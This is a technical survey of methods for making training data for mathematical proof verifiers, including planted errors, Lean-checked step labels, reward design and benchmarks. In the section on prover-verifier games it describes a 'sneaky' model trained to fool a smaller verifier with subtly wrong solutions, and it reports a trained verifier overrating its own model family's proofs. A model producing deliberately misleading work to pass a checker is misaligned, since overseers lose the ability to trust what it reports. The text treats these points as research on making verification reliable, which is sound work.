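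On two recent olympiads, M3, combined with a search that repeatedly checks and repairs candidate proofs, submitted nine proofs that the system rated 7 out of 7, and expert reviewers found all nine complete and correct. On the more routine problems, however, the reviewers found long case-by-case arguments that never got to the central idea. The stricter reward encourages writing out every case, because the prover loses its reward whenever one of three judges sees a gap.

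## Asking a person or model to plant a mistake in a correct proof

A person or model inserts an error at a chosen place in a correct proof and records the change, so the proof comes with its label and the location of its flaw. This avoids much of the judging that refilled and rephrased proofs require.

### Why planting is easier than finding

Problem 1 of the 2025 USAMO illustrates the idea. Given positive integers k and d, the solver must find a number N such that every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d for every odd n greater than N.

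The official proof numbers the digits from the right, starting at i = 0. Digit i is r/2^i rounded down, where r is the remainder when n^(k−i) is divided by 2^(i+1)·n. Both n^(k−i) and 2^(i+1)·n are multiples of n, so r is too. r can't be zero, because n^(k−i) is odd and 2^(i+1)·n is even. So r is at least n, every digit is at least n/2^(k−1) rounded down, and N = 2^(k−1)·(d + 1) is large enough.

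Changing the exponent k − 1 in this last formula to k − 2 makes the proof wrong. For k = 2 and d = 1, the new N is 2, which allows n = 3. But 3² = 9 is written 13 in base 6, and its first digit, 1, is not greater than d. Making the edit takes a few seconds, but a reader who doesn't know about it has to work through the whole argument.

Changing k − 1 to k looks like the same kind of error, but the proof stays correct because any larger N also works. Whoever plants the error therefore has to understand what the step is for, or some of the "incorrect" proofs will be correct. But that is much less than a verifier has to understand, so a weaker model might be able to make training data for a stronger one.

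### Planted bugs and sneaky solutions

OpenAI first tried planting mistakes in computer code, to train a model that writes code reviews (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several reviews of the altered code, which was easier because they knew which bug a good review had to mention.

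Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, even at finding ChatGPT's own bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this was because contractors agreed less about reviews of code with no known bug. If so, planted errors can help even when they are unlike natural ones, because they make the labels more reliable. The team still considered the difference between inserted and natural bugs a key limitation, and suggested training models to insert more natural ones.

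Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a model to do something similar in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The model solved grade-school problems and was rewarded for convincing a much smaller verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In early rounds, the sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes, but later ones had subtler flaws in otherwise sound text. Kirchner and colleagues propose using the sneaky model to plant errors for training critics. However, their method confirms that a sneaky solution is wrong by having a program compare its final answer with the correct one, and a proof usually has no final answer to compare.

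### GPT-4.1 plants errors for o4-mini

In an experiment with models from 2025, a researcher applied the idea to proofs by having GPT-4.1 plant subtle mistakes in 2,000 proofs from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs of standard theorems. GPT-4.1 is weaker at mathematics than o4-mini, the main model trained on the results. GPT-4.1 also rated each proof's difficulty from 1 to 5, and the researcher used only those rated 2, which had seemed the most useful in early trials. None of the training problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

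The verifier had to state its confidence p, from 0 to 100, that a proof was correct. Its reward in reinforcement learning was

R = 1 − |p − t|/100,

or −0.2 if the answer was badly formatted. The target t was presumably 100 for an intact proof and 0 for a damaged one.

The researcher wanted calibrated confidence, meaning that proofs rated 70 should be correct about 70% of the time. But this formula doesn't reward calibration. Suppose the verifier is 70% sure that a proof is correct. Its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it answers 70, but 0.70 if it answers 100. The best answer is 0 or 100 unless the verifier is exactly 50% sure. Squaring the error would fix this, because the verifier would then get the highest expected reward by reporting its actual confidence.

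The trained o4-mini still did well on competition proofs when its confidence was rescaled to the 0–7 scale and compared with human experts' scores. On the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, its total differed from the experts' by an average of 5.91 points out of 42. This error was 46% smaller than before training and also smaller than that of o3, a stronger model. On the 2025 IMO, the trained model beat the untrained o4-mini but not o3.

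Part of the USAMO gain could come from general strictness. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which had human experts grade models' solutions to the same six problems, found the models of early 2025 inadequate at rigorous proof. When many proofs deserve low marks, a verifier gets closer to the experts' grades by lowering all its scores. But lowering every score wouldn't change which proof it rates highest, and the trained o4-mini also got better at choosing between proofs. When it picked one of four proofs per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro's USAMO score rose by 46% and o3's by 32%. The scores fell when the untrained o4-mini or GPT-4.1 did the choosing. These results come from only six problems, so the percentages are rough.

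The smaller open models barely improved on competition proofs. Qwen3-30B came 1.8% closer to the experts on the USAMO, and Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B also improved only slightly. Yet all of them had improved on held-out ProofWiki proofs, where the average reward rose by 23% for Qwen3-8B, compared with only 13% for o4-mini. The researcher suspects that generalising from ProofWiki to competition proofs needs a strong base model. The open models were also trained for only 55 steps, which may be too few. They may also have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's edits, or to notice departures from ProofWiki texts they had seen before, neither of which helps with a new olympiad proof.

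The trained o4-mini graded stronger models' proofs less accurately than weaker models' proofs, probably because the stronger models' errors are less obvious. On IMO problems, it also overrated proofs by OpenAI's o-series models, especially its own. Both are serious weaknesses in a verifier meant to supervise models as they improve.

### Choosing the score before the error

Ospanov and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, first choose how many points a proof should lose, then plant errors worth that many points. This requires a marking scheme that lists how many of the 7 points each part of the argument is worth.

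They began by making 48 flawed solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems by hand. Two experts graded all 48 independently and then resolved their disagreements. Their original grades were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%. Of the 71 planted errors they classified, 27 were logical gaps, 18 were misapplied theorems and 12 were conceptual errors, such as a wrong construction. The rest were calculation mistakes or incomplete justifications.

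To make more, they built TROJAN, a pipeline in which Claude Opus 4.6 does every step:

1. The model receives a problem, its reference proof, the marking scheme, a target score for each part and one worked example. It writes a flawed proof and explains each deduction. It may copy the parts that should earn full marks.
2. With a different prompt, the same model grades the flawed proof part by part and compares the result with the target. If a part would earn too many points, it suggests a more serious error that a student could plausibly make. If a part would earn too few, it suggests a partial repair.
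3. The model revises the proof with as few changes as possible, and step 2 repeats.

The loop stops once the critic has accepted the proof in two consecutive rounds, or after five rounds. Ospanov and colleagues chose these numbers by having experts grade only ten proofs for each combination of settings. Raising the limit from five rounds to seven appeared to make the scores much less accurate, but the difference is probably noise, since the extra rounds affect only proofs that the critic hasn't yet accepted.

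The prompt's only worked example is the base-2n proof above, with a target score of 6 out of 7. The flawed version is almost word for word the reference proof, but it omits the remark that n^k has at most k digits, which holds because n^k is less than (2n)^k. The prompt tells the model not to simulate errors by merely deleting lines, but this example does so. Most readers would also supply the missing remark without noticing. The flawed proof would count as correct under a 5-point threshold like the Open Proof Corpus's, so anyone using TROJAN to train a true-or-false verifier would have to choose lower target scores.

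### How often the planted score is right

The finished collection has 200 proofs from the USAMO of 2025 and 2026, the 2025 IMO and the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. Two experts graded 50 of them as an audit. The target score was within one point of the experts' grade for 83% of the proofs and within two points for 90%.

Ospanov and colleagues consider this high quality, but about one target in six was off by two points or more. Differences in human judgment can't explain these discrepancies, because the two experts were never more than one point apart on these proofs. The same model had planted the errors and checked them, so knowing where an error is isn't enough to determine how much it matters.

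The main measure of agreement in this work is the quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of grades) / (the same average if the grades were paired at random).

Kappa is 1 when two sets of grades agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.78 between the target scores and the experts' grades in the audit, and 0.76 between the two experts who graded the 48 handmade proofs.

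### Training on the damaged proofs

Ospanov and colleagues then trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, to imitate the planted scores and explanations. Both models graded without reasoning first. The table gives each model's kappa with expert grades before and after training, with and without access to the reference proof and marking scheme.

| Model and test proofs | With reference and scheme | Without |
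|---|---|---|
| 9B, USAMO 2025 | 0.02 → 0.35 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| 9B, USAMO 2025, none of its problems in training | 0.02 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.08 |
| 27B, USAMO 2025 | 0.36 → 0.47 | −0.11 → 0.06 |
| 9B, ProofBench | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.47 → 0.53 |
| 27B, ProofBench | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.49 → 0.48 |

The USAMO test proofs are apparently the 48 handmade ones. In the first and third rows, the training data included other damaged proofs of the same six problems. Without these proofs, the 9B model's gain with a reference was about a third smaller. Some of that drop may be due to the smaller training set.

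Even the remaining gain may be smaller than it seems, because training may have mostly made up for turning off the model's reasoning. In Ospanov and colleagues' main comparison, where models normally reason before grading, the untrained 9B model had a kappa of about 0.31 on the handmade proofs.

Without a reference, as with a new theorem, the 9B model learned almost nothing on the USAMO proofs. The 27B model seems to have improved, since its typical error (root mean square) fell from 4.12 points to 2.50. But before training, it had graded 3.40 points too low on average, and afterwards only 0.21 too high. The mean squared error is the square of this average error plus the variance of the errors, so one can separate the two:

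- before: √(4.12² − 3.40²) ≈ 2.3 points
- after: √(2.50² − 0.21²) ≈ 2.5 points

With the average error removed, the grades were no more accurate than before, so the model had learned how high to grade overall but not how to tell which proofs were worse.

Another result supports using a weaker model to plant the errors. Ospanov and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the less capable DeepSeek-V4-Flash and left out the USAMO 2025 problems. But the Opus figures they use for comparison match the run that included those problems, which puts Opus ahead when the grader has a reference. A fairer comparison leaves the USAMO problems out for both generators. The 9B model then reached 0.23 with either generator when it had a reference. Without one, it reached 0.17 with DeepSeek's errors and 0.08 with Opus's.

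### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Models graded proofs with TROJAN's errors slightly better than proofs with handmade ones, with a kappa 0.07 higher on 48 proofs of each kind, all for the 2025 USAMO. Models that did well on one set also tended to do well on the other, so a synthetic set is a reasonable substitute for a handmade one when comparing verifiers. But both sets contain planted errors, so this is only weak evidence about natural ones.

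The ProofBench results in the table are more informative, because models wrote those proofs from scratch. Training helped the 9B model with and without a reference, but barely changed the 27B model's kappa. So training on planted errors can help a small model detect natural ones. The 27B model did become less lenient without a reference, with its grades averaging 0.28 points too high instead of 1.04.

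A comparison with ProofBench also shows a large difference between the two kinds of error. The untrained 9B model, when given a reference proof, had a kappa of 0.70 on ProofBench but only 0.02 on the damaged USAMO proofs, which it graded more than three points too high on average. Part of this gap may come from the mix of grades, since kappa tends to be higher when a set has many very good and very bad proofs. A damaged reference proof also still has the expected theorems in the expected order, and a weak grader may award points for that.

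Ospanov and colleagues report that Kimi-K2.5 graded one worthless solution 16 times with the marking scheme and 16 times without it. Without the scheme, it listed six major problems, starting with a misunderstanding of how to construct the graph that the proof depends on, and gave 0.69 points on average. With the scheme, it gave full marks every time and called the construction "a viable reformulation". Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini also graded closer to the experts without the scheme, but most of the stronger models benefited from it.

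Proofs with planted mistakes are useful for training a verifier that relies on appearances. However, like refilled proofs, they mostly follow the reference proof's approach, so they won't include some of the errors that models make when writing a proof from scratch.

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, make wrong answers to school problems more realistic by tying each one to a misconception. Their method checks that the misconception leads to the answer and can be inferred from it. This brought generated wrong answers closer to those experts write for multiple-choice tests. Misconceptions are harder to list for olympiad proofs, where many errors are gaps specific to one argument.

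### When a model meets its own kind of error

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on planted errors carries over to natural ones, using tasks simple enough to check every step. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write out solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudokus. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four steps with three lines each: a wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct step. The models learned to write the admission and the correct step, but not the wrong step.

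The planted errors imitated those that models make when trained only on correct solutions, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To check this for multiplication, the team collected 100 solutions with natural errors per model and drew 10,000 planted errors for each. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors matched a planted error digit for digit.

To test the models, Wu and colleagues cut off a solution right after its first error and let the model continue. Gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted errors in multiplication but only 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones, though the team doesn't report the same check there that planted errors match natural ones. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. Final accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points for every model.

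Since the planted errors included nearly all the natural ones, the difference must lie largely in where they occur. A planted error can fall on a step the model usually gets right, and the model detects the error because it would have written that step differently. A natural error tends to fall where the model is likely to go wrong, so the model accepts the wrong step as correct. Consistent with this explanation, models that announced a mistake but failed to correct it usually wrote the same wrong step again.

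This is only indirect evidence about proof verifiers, which don't have to repair or continue a proof and often check proofs written by a different kind of model. The models in the study were also tiny and learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning may work better. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that adding synthetic errors to reinforcement learning raised models' accuracy by 43% on average when the conversation already contained their own earlier mistakes. The o4-mini experiment also used reinforcement learning, and its training carried over to proofs by other models.

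But a verifier's main task is to recognise errors, and Gemma-3's performance at this collapsed. A verifier is also likely to share blind spots with the model whose proofs it checks, especially if both come from the same family. Shared blind spots could explain why the trained o4-mini gave its own IMO proofs high marks. Planted errors may therefore have to fall on the steps that the verifier itself tends to get wrong, as well as match the types and frequencies of natural errors.

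Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to plant the errors. In these early attempts, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural. TROJAN's critic flags errors that seem artificially inserted. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) also prompts a model to plant errors in formal Lean proofs.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use only honest mistakes by Claude as negative examples, and they acknowledge that these may cover a narrower range of errors than a verifier should detect. Someone who plants errors can choose which kinds to include, even ones that current models rarely make.

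## Using Lean to find the mistakes in a proof

Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that verifiers should be trained on mistakes that models actually make, at the steps where models tend to go wrong. Unlike with planted errors, the locations of these mistakes aren't known in advance. A proof assistant can find them with little effort, but only in formal proofs.

### Verifiers trained on formal steps

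*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to find mistakes with formal verification tools. In its method, FoVer, a small language model writes solutions in formal notation and an automatic tool checks each step. The tool is Z3 for logic problems and Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, for proofs that check answers to school word problems. FoVer produced 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, and labelled them all without human annotators.

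In one example, the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and the goal is C. Step 1 derives B from A and "A implies B". Step 2 derives C from B and "A implies B". Z3 tests a step by looking for a case in which everything the step cites is true and its conclusion is false. It finds no such case for step 1, but it finds one for step 2, with A and B true and C false, so step 2 is wrong. C does follow from the premises, but step 2 should have cited "B implies C" instead of "A implies B".

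Training on formal steps also helped Llama 3.1 8B judge solutions in English. On ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions in which people marked the first error, the model scored a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one 67.4% of the time before this training and 77.3% after.

But the trained verifier could be too strict. One problem asks for the integer x with 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9, and a solution correctly narrows this to 4.2 < x < 5.44. The exact upper bound is 5.444..., but the rounding can't affect the answer, which is 5. The untrained model scored this step 1.00, and the trained one scored it 0.68. Kamoi and colleagues suspect that training on formal labels makes a verifier penalize harmless imprecision.

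### One sentence for each line of Lean

FoVer's training data contains no proofs in prose. LeanPRM, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026, uses Lean to label prose proofs. A Claude model receives a theorem stated in Lean and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the line of Lean that carries it out. The sentences must form a complete proof by themselves, without mentioning Lean.

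The model writes the whole proof in one attempt and gets no feedback on whether its Lean code works. With feedback, it would repair its mistakes or give up, and there would be no unintentional errors to label. The prompt allows wrong attempts but doesn't ask for mistakes.

Lean then checks the lines in order. Steps before the first failure are labeled correct, and the failing step and all later ones are labeled incorrect. A second model call takes the theorem, the steps and Lean's error message, and classifies the failure as mathematical or only syntactic. If only the syntax failed, the model may patch the line once without changing the argument, and the proof is kept only if it then passes. The model can also discard an attempt, for instance when the sentences and the Lean code describe different mathematics. The verifier later trains on the sentences and labels alone and never receives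 the Lean code.

The main example in the paper is a six-step proof about a group, which is a set with an operation like multiplication, except that xy and yx may differ. Step 5 asserts without a reason that conjugating x by y leaves x unchanged, meaning yxy⁻¹ = x. Multiplying both sides by y on the right gives yx = xy, so the step assumes that x and y commute, which group elements often don't. For example, among the permutations of three objects, conjugating the swap of the first two by the swap of the last two gives the swap of the first and third. Lean rejects step 5, so steps 1 to 4 count as correct and steps 5 and 6 as incorrect.

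### The proofs and their errors

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from about 17,800 theorem statements and ended up with 10,634 labelled proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect. The proofs contain about 152,000 steps, and no person labelled any of them.

Almost all the theorems come from two public collections. The team chose hard problems from NuminaMath-LEAN, and three-quarters of the proofs for these are incorrect, compared with about 6% for Lean-Workbook. A verifier could therefore judge 84% of the proofs correctly by recognising which collection the problem came from. To remove this shortcut, the team repeated proofs with the rarer label until both labels were equally common within each collection, so each incorrect Lean-Workbook proof appears about 17 times.

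The second model also sorts the failures into ten classes. Six are mathematical:

- an unjustified assumption
- an inequality with the wrong direction or no justification
- a wrong example or construction
- a missing case or condition
- a false algebraic identity
- an error about divisibility or remainders

The other four classes concern the formalisation: a library theorem whose formal conditions don't hold, a rewrite in the wrong direction, an automatic command that can't do what the model uses it for, and a class for everything else. The team eventually removed all proofs in these four classes, because most of the rejected steps were sound.

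### When Lean rejects sound mathematics

A line of Lean that passes proves what it states, but a failure shows only that this particular line doesn't prove the claim, which may still be true and well justified.

One attempt that the team removed proves that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. It sets n = dk and uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, with x = 2^d, y = 1 and m = k. The proof is correct, but its Lean code refers to the library theorem in a form that the installed version doesn't accept. Lean therefore rejects step 3, and the last three of the five steps count as incorrect.

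*LeanSide*, the system that checks students' proofs, has the same problem on a smaller scale. Among 1,020 correct steps it translated faithfully, experts found 40 that it wrongly rejected. Some followed an unusual approach for which its library had no suitable lemma. Others omitted something any reader would know. For example, a student might write the matrix product P = UΣV without giving the matrices' dimensions, and the system could then treat the letters as ordinary numbers. Some claims that students found obvious also required a long formal proof.

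False rejections should be more common in LeanPRM than in *LeanSide*. *LeanSide* uses a prover to search for a formal proof of each step, while LeanPRM tests one line that a model wrote without feedback and allows only a small repair.

To find out how common they are, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 100 proofs without seeing their labels, before they removed any classes. It gave a usable answer for 99. Of the 52 proofs labelled correct, it disputed one. Of the 47 labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in 20.

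They then showed Claude Opus 5 the first rejected step from 30 proofs in each of six classes and asked whether the step was true and adequately justified.

| Class of the first failure | Share of all incorrect proofs | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in the wrong direction | 2.7% | 28 of 30 |
| Library theorem misapplied | 9.2% | 26 of 30 |
| Other formal failure | 9.5% | 26 of 30 |
| Automatic command misused | 13.4% | 23 of 30 |
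| Unjustified assumption | 21.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality | 11.3% | 13 of 30 |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the first four classes. The last two are the largest that remain and make up about half of the negative examples in the final data. In both, the judge still found 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. The researchers explain that most of these steps are correct but failed in Lean for formal reasons, and that the second model mistook them for mathematical errors.

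If the rate of 43% holds for these two classes, more than a fifth of all negative examples begin with a step that isn't wrong. The four smaller mathematical classes, which the team didn't audit by class, would add to that share. Human checkers disputed about 5% of the masked proofs and 19% of the rephrased proofs that Yang and colleagues kept as negative examples. But the checkers judged whole proofs, and a proof can contain a real error after a sound step that Lean rejected.

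The figures depend on the accuracy of the judge, which is also a language model. It comes from the same family as the Claude models that wrote the proofs, so it may overlook the same mistakes, which would make the labels look worse than they are. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of sound steps across both classes runs from about 31% to 57%. A mathematician could check the 26 disputed steps in a few hours, but no one has reported doing so.

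### Which step Lean marks

When a proof is wrong, Lean may reject a different step from the one a reader would object to. One theorem in the training data states that for every k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some number n larger than N divides the sum of the kth powers of its divisors. In step 2, the model proposes n = 1, which can't be larger than every N. Lean accepts this step because a proof may propose any number. It rejects step 4, where the model tries to show that 1 is larger than N. Step 5 states that 1 divides 1, which is true, but the step counts as incorrect because it comes after the failure.

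The model also gives the error away in step 4 by calling the step "the weak point of this attempted construction". A filter removes incorrect proofs if the first rejected step contains an admission of the error, such as "invalid" or "does not follow", but it missed this one. A verifier could learn to look for such admissions, which models rarely make in ordinary proofs.

In a harder example from LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 proofs that the team kept for testing, Lean seems to have marked the wrong step. The proof must show that any 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 23 include four whose product is a fourth power. There are nine such primes, and each has an odd or even exponent in a number's factorization, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. If two numbers have the same pattern, their product is a square.

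Step 5 is the claim that n such numbers always contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The step includes a valid argument for this. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must match, so one can set those two aside and repeat. Lean still rejected the line, and the second model classified it as an unjustified assumption.

The actual gap is in step 6, which replaces the pairs with the set of square roots of their products and assumes that this set is just as large. Different pairs can have the same root. For example, 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². The gap is easy to close because two such pairs already solve the problem, as in 2 × 18 × 4 × 9 = 6⁴. The Lean code for step 5 already refers to the roots, which may be why it failed, but someone reading only the prose can't see that.

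Two of the commercial models that the team tested marked step 6 as the first error, and the benchmark counts them as wrong. A LeanPRM verifier from a longer training run marked step 5 and gets full credit. So the benchmark partly measures how well a verifier predicts Lean's behaviour.

### Rewarding the right location

A LeanPRM verifier labels each step correct or incorrect and then gives an overall verdict. Let R_c be the share of the correct steps that it labels correct, and R_i the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The reward is

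r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. If the proof contains an error, R_step is R_c × R_i. If it doesn't, R_step is 1 when the verifier labels every step correct, and 0 otherwise.

In the proof about the group, steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that objects only to step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2, so R_step is 0.5. Its verdict is right, so

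r = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65.

For this proof, a verifier that accepts every step gets a reward of 0, and one that rejects every step gets 0.3. Rejecting every step would get the full reward if the reward depended only on the verdict, as it does for ProofRM. LeanPRM's reward still doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons, so a verifier can be rewarded for rejecting the right step for a wrong reason.

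The reward also differs for early and late objections. A verifier that rejects everything from step 4 onwards gets 0.7 × 3/4 + 0.3 = 0.825, while one that objects one step late gets 0.65. Objecting too early is therefore safer when the error is near the end of a proof.

### Comparison with human labels

To compare Lean's labels with human ones, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on LeanPRM and PRM800K. PRM800K contains about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) reports that PRM800K's makers picked about 5% of the data at random and, for the rest, used the current verifier to rank several solutions per problem and gave annotators the most convincing wrong ones. This focuses human effort on errors that a verifier tends to miss, but it requires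 already knowing which solutions are wrong, for instance from a known final answer.

Both verifiers trained for 500 rounds on 64 proofs or solutions each. The table gives their scores on five tests. The measures differ from test to test, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
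| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The LeanPRM verifier scored highest on four of the five benchmarks. On LeanPRM-Bench, a verifier gets credit for a proof only if its label for every step matches Lean's. That benchmark comes from the same pipeline as the training data, so a verifier that has learned Lean's peculiarities has an advantage there. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence because both contain competition proofs graded by people. The LeanPRM verifier's lead there is still more than nine points.

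The gains over the untrained model on Hard2Verify are less informative. Guessing would score 50 on that test, and the untrained model scored 37.1, presumably because many of its answers were in the wrong format and counted as errors.

The lead over PRM800K doesn't prove that Lean labels steps better than people do. LeanPRM consists of proofs, as do these two benchmarks, while PRM800K consists of shorter solutions to problems with a final answer. The 500 rounds of training also covered less than half of PRM800K but went through LeanPRM about three times. More rounds might not have helped the PRM800K verifier much, though, because it had nearly stopped improving on its own validation data.

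Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to solve problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The share of validation problems it solved rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score on LeanPRM-Bench stayed at 48. So the improvement on LeanPRM-Bench came from practice at checking proofs, not from extra mathematical training in general.

### The loss on ProcessBench

Training on LeanPRM barely changed the score on ProcessBench, where the verifier trained on PRM800K scored 8.1 points higher. Part of its advantage comes from ProcessBench containing the same kind of short solution as PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the gap comes from different rules about omissions. LeanPRM counts the first unjustified step as an error even if its claim is true, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it makes the solution invalid. A verifier trained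 on LeanPRM is therefore likely to report errors too early on ProcessBench.

They haven't tested this explanation directly, but a longer training run is consistent with it. During that run, the number of times the verifier flagged a step earlier than the one people had marked rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379.

Sound steps that LeanPRM labels incorrect could have the same effect. But the last rise came within 50 rounds of switching to the final data, from which the team had removed the classes with the most such steps. If these bad labels were the main cause, the switch should have reduced early objections. Someone would have to read the early objections to settle the question.

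### Choosing one proof out of sixteen

The improvement is much smaller in best-of-k selection. IMO-GradingBench has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 problems. For each problem, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues drew 16 proofs and picked one at random from those the verifier accepted. The chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time with the LeanPRM verifier, 33.2% with the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% with a random choice. LeanPRM's gain over a random choice is about one more correct proof across the 30 problems.

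The figure of 35.9% is lower than the score of 66.4 in the table would suggest. That score is the average of the verifier's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Since about 30% of the proofs are correct, a score of 66.4 implies that at least 39% of the proofs it accepts are correct across all problems combined. The 35.9% figure gives every problem equal weight. Part of the verifier's score may therefore come from accepting more proofs of easy problems, which doesn't help in choosing between proofs of the same problem.

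The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all the proofs, so choosing from those it accepted was almost the same as choosing at random.

### Flawed proofs written in Lean

*FormalRewardBench*, from May 2026, tests whether language models can tell correct Lean proofs from flawed ones without running Lean. Its makers want graders that can give partial credit, because Lean rejects a nearly finished proof just as it rejects a hopeless one. The benchmark has 250 pairs of proofs, each with a correct and an incorrect proof of the same olympiad-level statement. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the incorrect proofs in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

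- It made one small change to a correct proof, such as using the wrong hypothesis.
- It added comments defending a proof that another model had got wrong.
- It wrote Python code in place of a Lean proof.
- It wrote a proof with a typical mistake, as instructed.
- It wrote a long and elaborate proof that fails.

Strictly, only the small changes and the typical mistakes are planted errors. The proofs with misleading comments began as real attempts that failed, and the published prompt for the long proofs doesn't include an instruction to make a mistake.

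Except for the Python code, every incorrect proof had to be readable by Lean and then fail its check, which rules out edits that leave the proof correct. Another filter removed proofs with trivial errors, such as a stray symbol. The makers also read a sample of 50 pairs.

In the main test, a model is given each pair of proofs in both orders and has to pick the correct one both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 59.8%. Models trained to write Lean proofs did worst, with none above 24.4%, so skill at writing proofs again didn't carry over to judging them. One of these models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it mostly picked whichever proof came first.

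Some models trained to compare answers relied on how the answers looked. CompassJudger-14B recognised the Python code in all 50 pairs but succeeded on only one of the 50 pairs with a long, elaborate proof.

Labels like these can teach a model to follow what each line of a formal proof does, but many of the errors may disappear when the proof is written in prose. To illustrate a small change, the paper takes a proof that a < b and b < c imply a < c, and swaps the two hypotheses. Lean rejects the result because its theorem takes them in a fixed order. In words, the altered proof says that a < c because b < c and a < b, which is correct. The paper's example of a long proof shows that n + 0 = 0 + n and that 0 + n = n, then ends with an automatic command that, according to the paper, can't combine the two facts, though any reader can.

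These are toy examples, and some errors in the olympiad proofs should remain after translation, such as a missing case or a misused induction hypothesis. To train a prose verifier on such proofs, one would have to translate each one and check that the prose version is still wrong. Lean can't do that check, so a person or a model would still have to judge the proofs.

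## What makes a flawed proof hard to detect

Whatever method produces the flawed proofs, a person or a model has to judge some of them, and any flawed proof they accept enters the training data as a positive example. Six properties recur in the flawed proofs that readers accept. Researchers have varied some of these properties and measured the effect, but have only observed the others among readers' mistakes.

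| Property | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The proof omits something but states nothing false | Observed |
| The conclusion is true | Tested on people with short everyday arguments, observed in proofs |
| The flaw is deep in a long, mostly correct text | Partly tested, in simple logic |
| The proof has an expert's style and vocabulary | Partly tested, by restyling proofs |
| Each step looks fine but the overall plan fails | Observed |
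| A strong author wrote the proof | Tested on models and on people |

### Omissions and true conclusions

Logical gaps are the most common flaw in model-written proofs. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), an average of 85.0% of models' solutions failed a check for logical gaps, and 59.7% generalised improperly from special cases. Only 6.8% contained a miscalculation. Many of the faulty solutions had the right final answer.

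Common errors aren't necessarily hard to detect. The best evidence on detection comes from Kong and colleagues, who sorted the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted by type of error. About 66% had reasoning errors (unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations). Another 22% had structural errors, meaning the argument was incomplete or referred wrongly to an earlier step. Only one proof had an assumption error, a category that includes misapplied theorems. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a weaker open model, accepted 251 flawed proofs with nearly the same mix of errors.

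These shares of the missed flaws don't give the rate at which the models miss each type. The errors that the same two models make when they write proofs allow a rough correction. Assumption errors account for 13% of GPT-5.5's failed proofs and 10% of Intern-S2's, and structural errors for 2% and 10%. If the test proofs have a similar mix, the verifiers catch nearly all the assumption errors and miss a disproportionate number of incomplete arguments. ProofRM, the verifier trained by Yang and colleagues, also caught slightly fewer incomplete arguments than unjustified assumptions. But the reasoning category includes both omissions and false statements, so its figures don't distinguish between them. A direct test would put an omission and a false statement at the same point of the same proof, and none of these studies does that.

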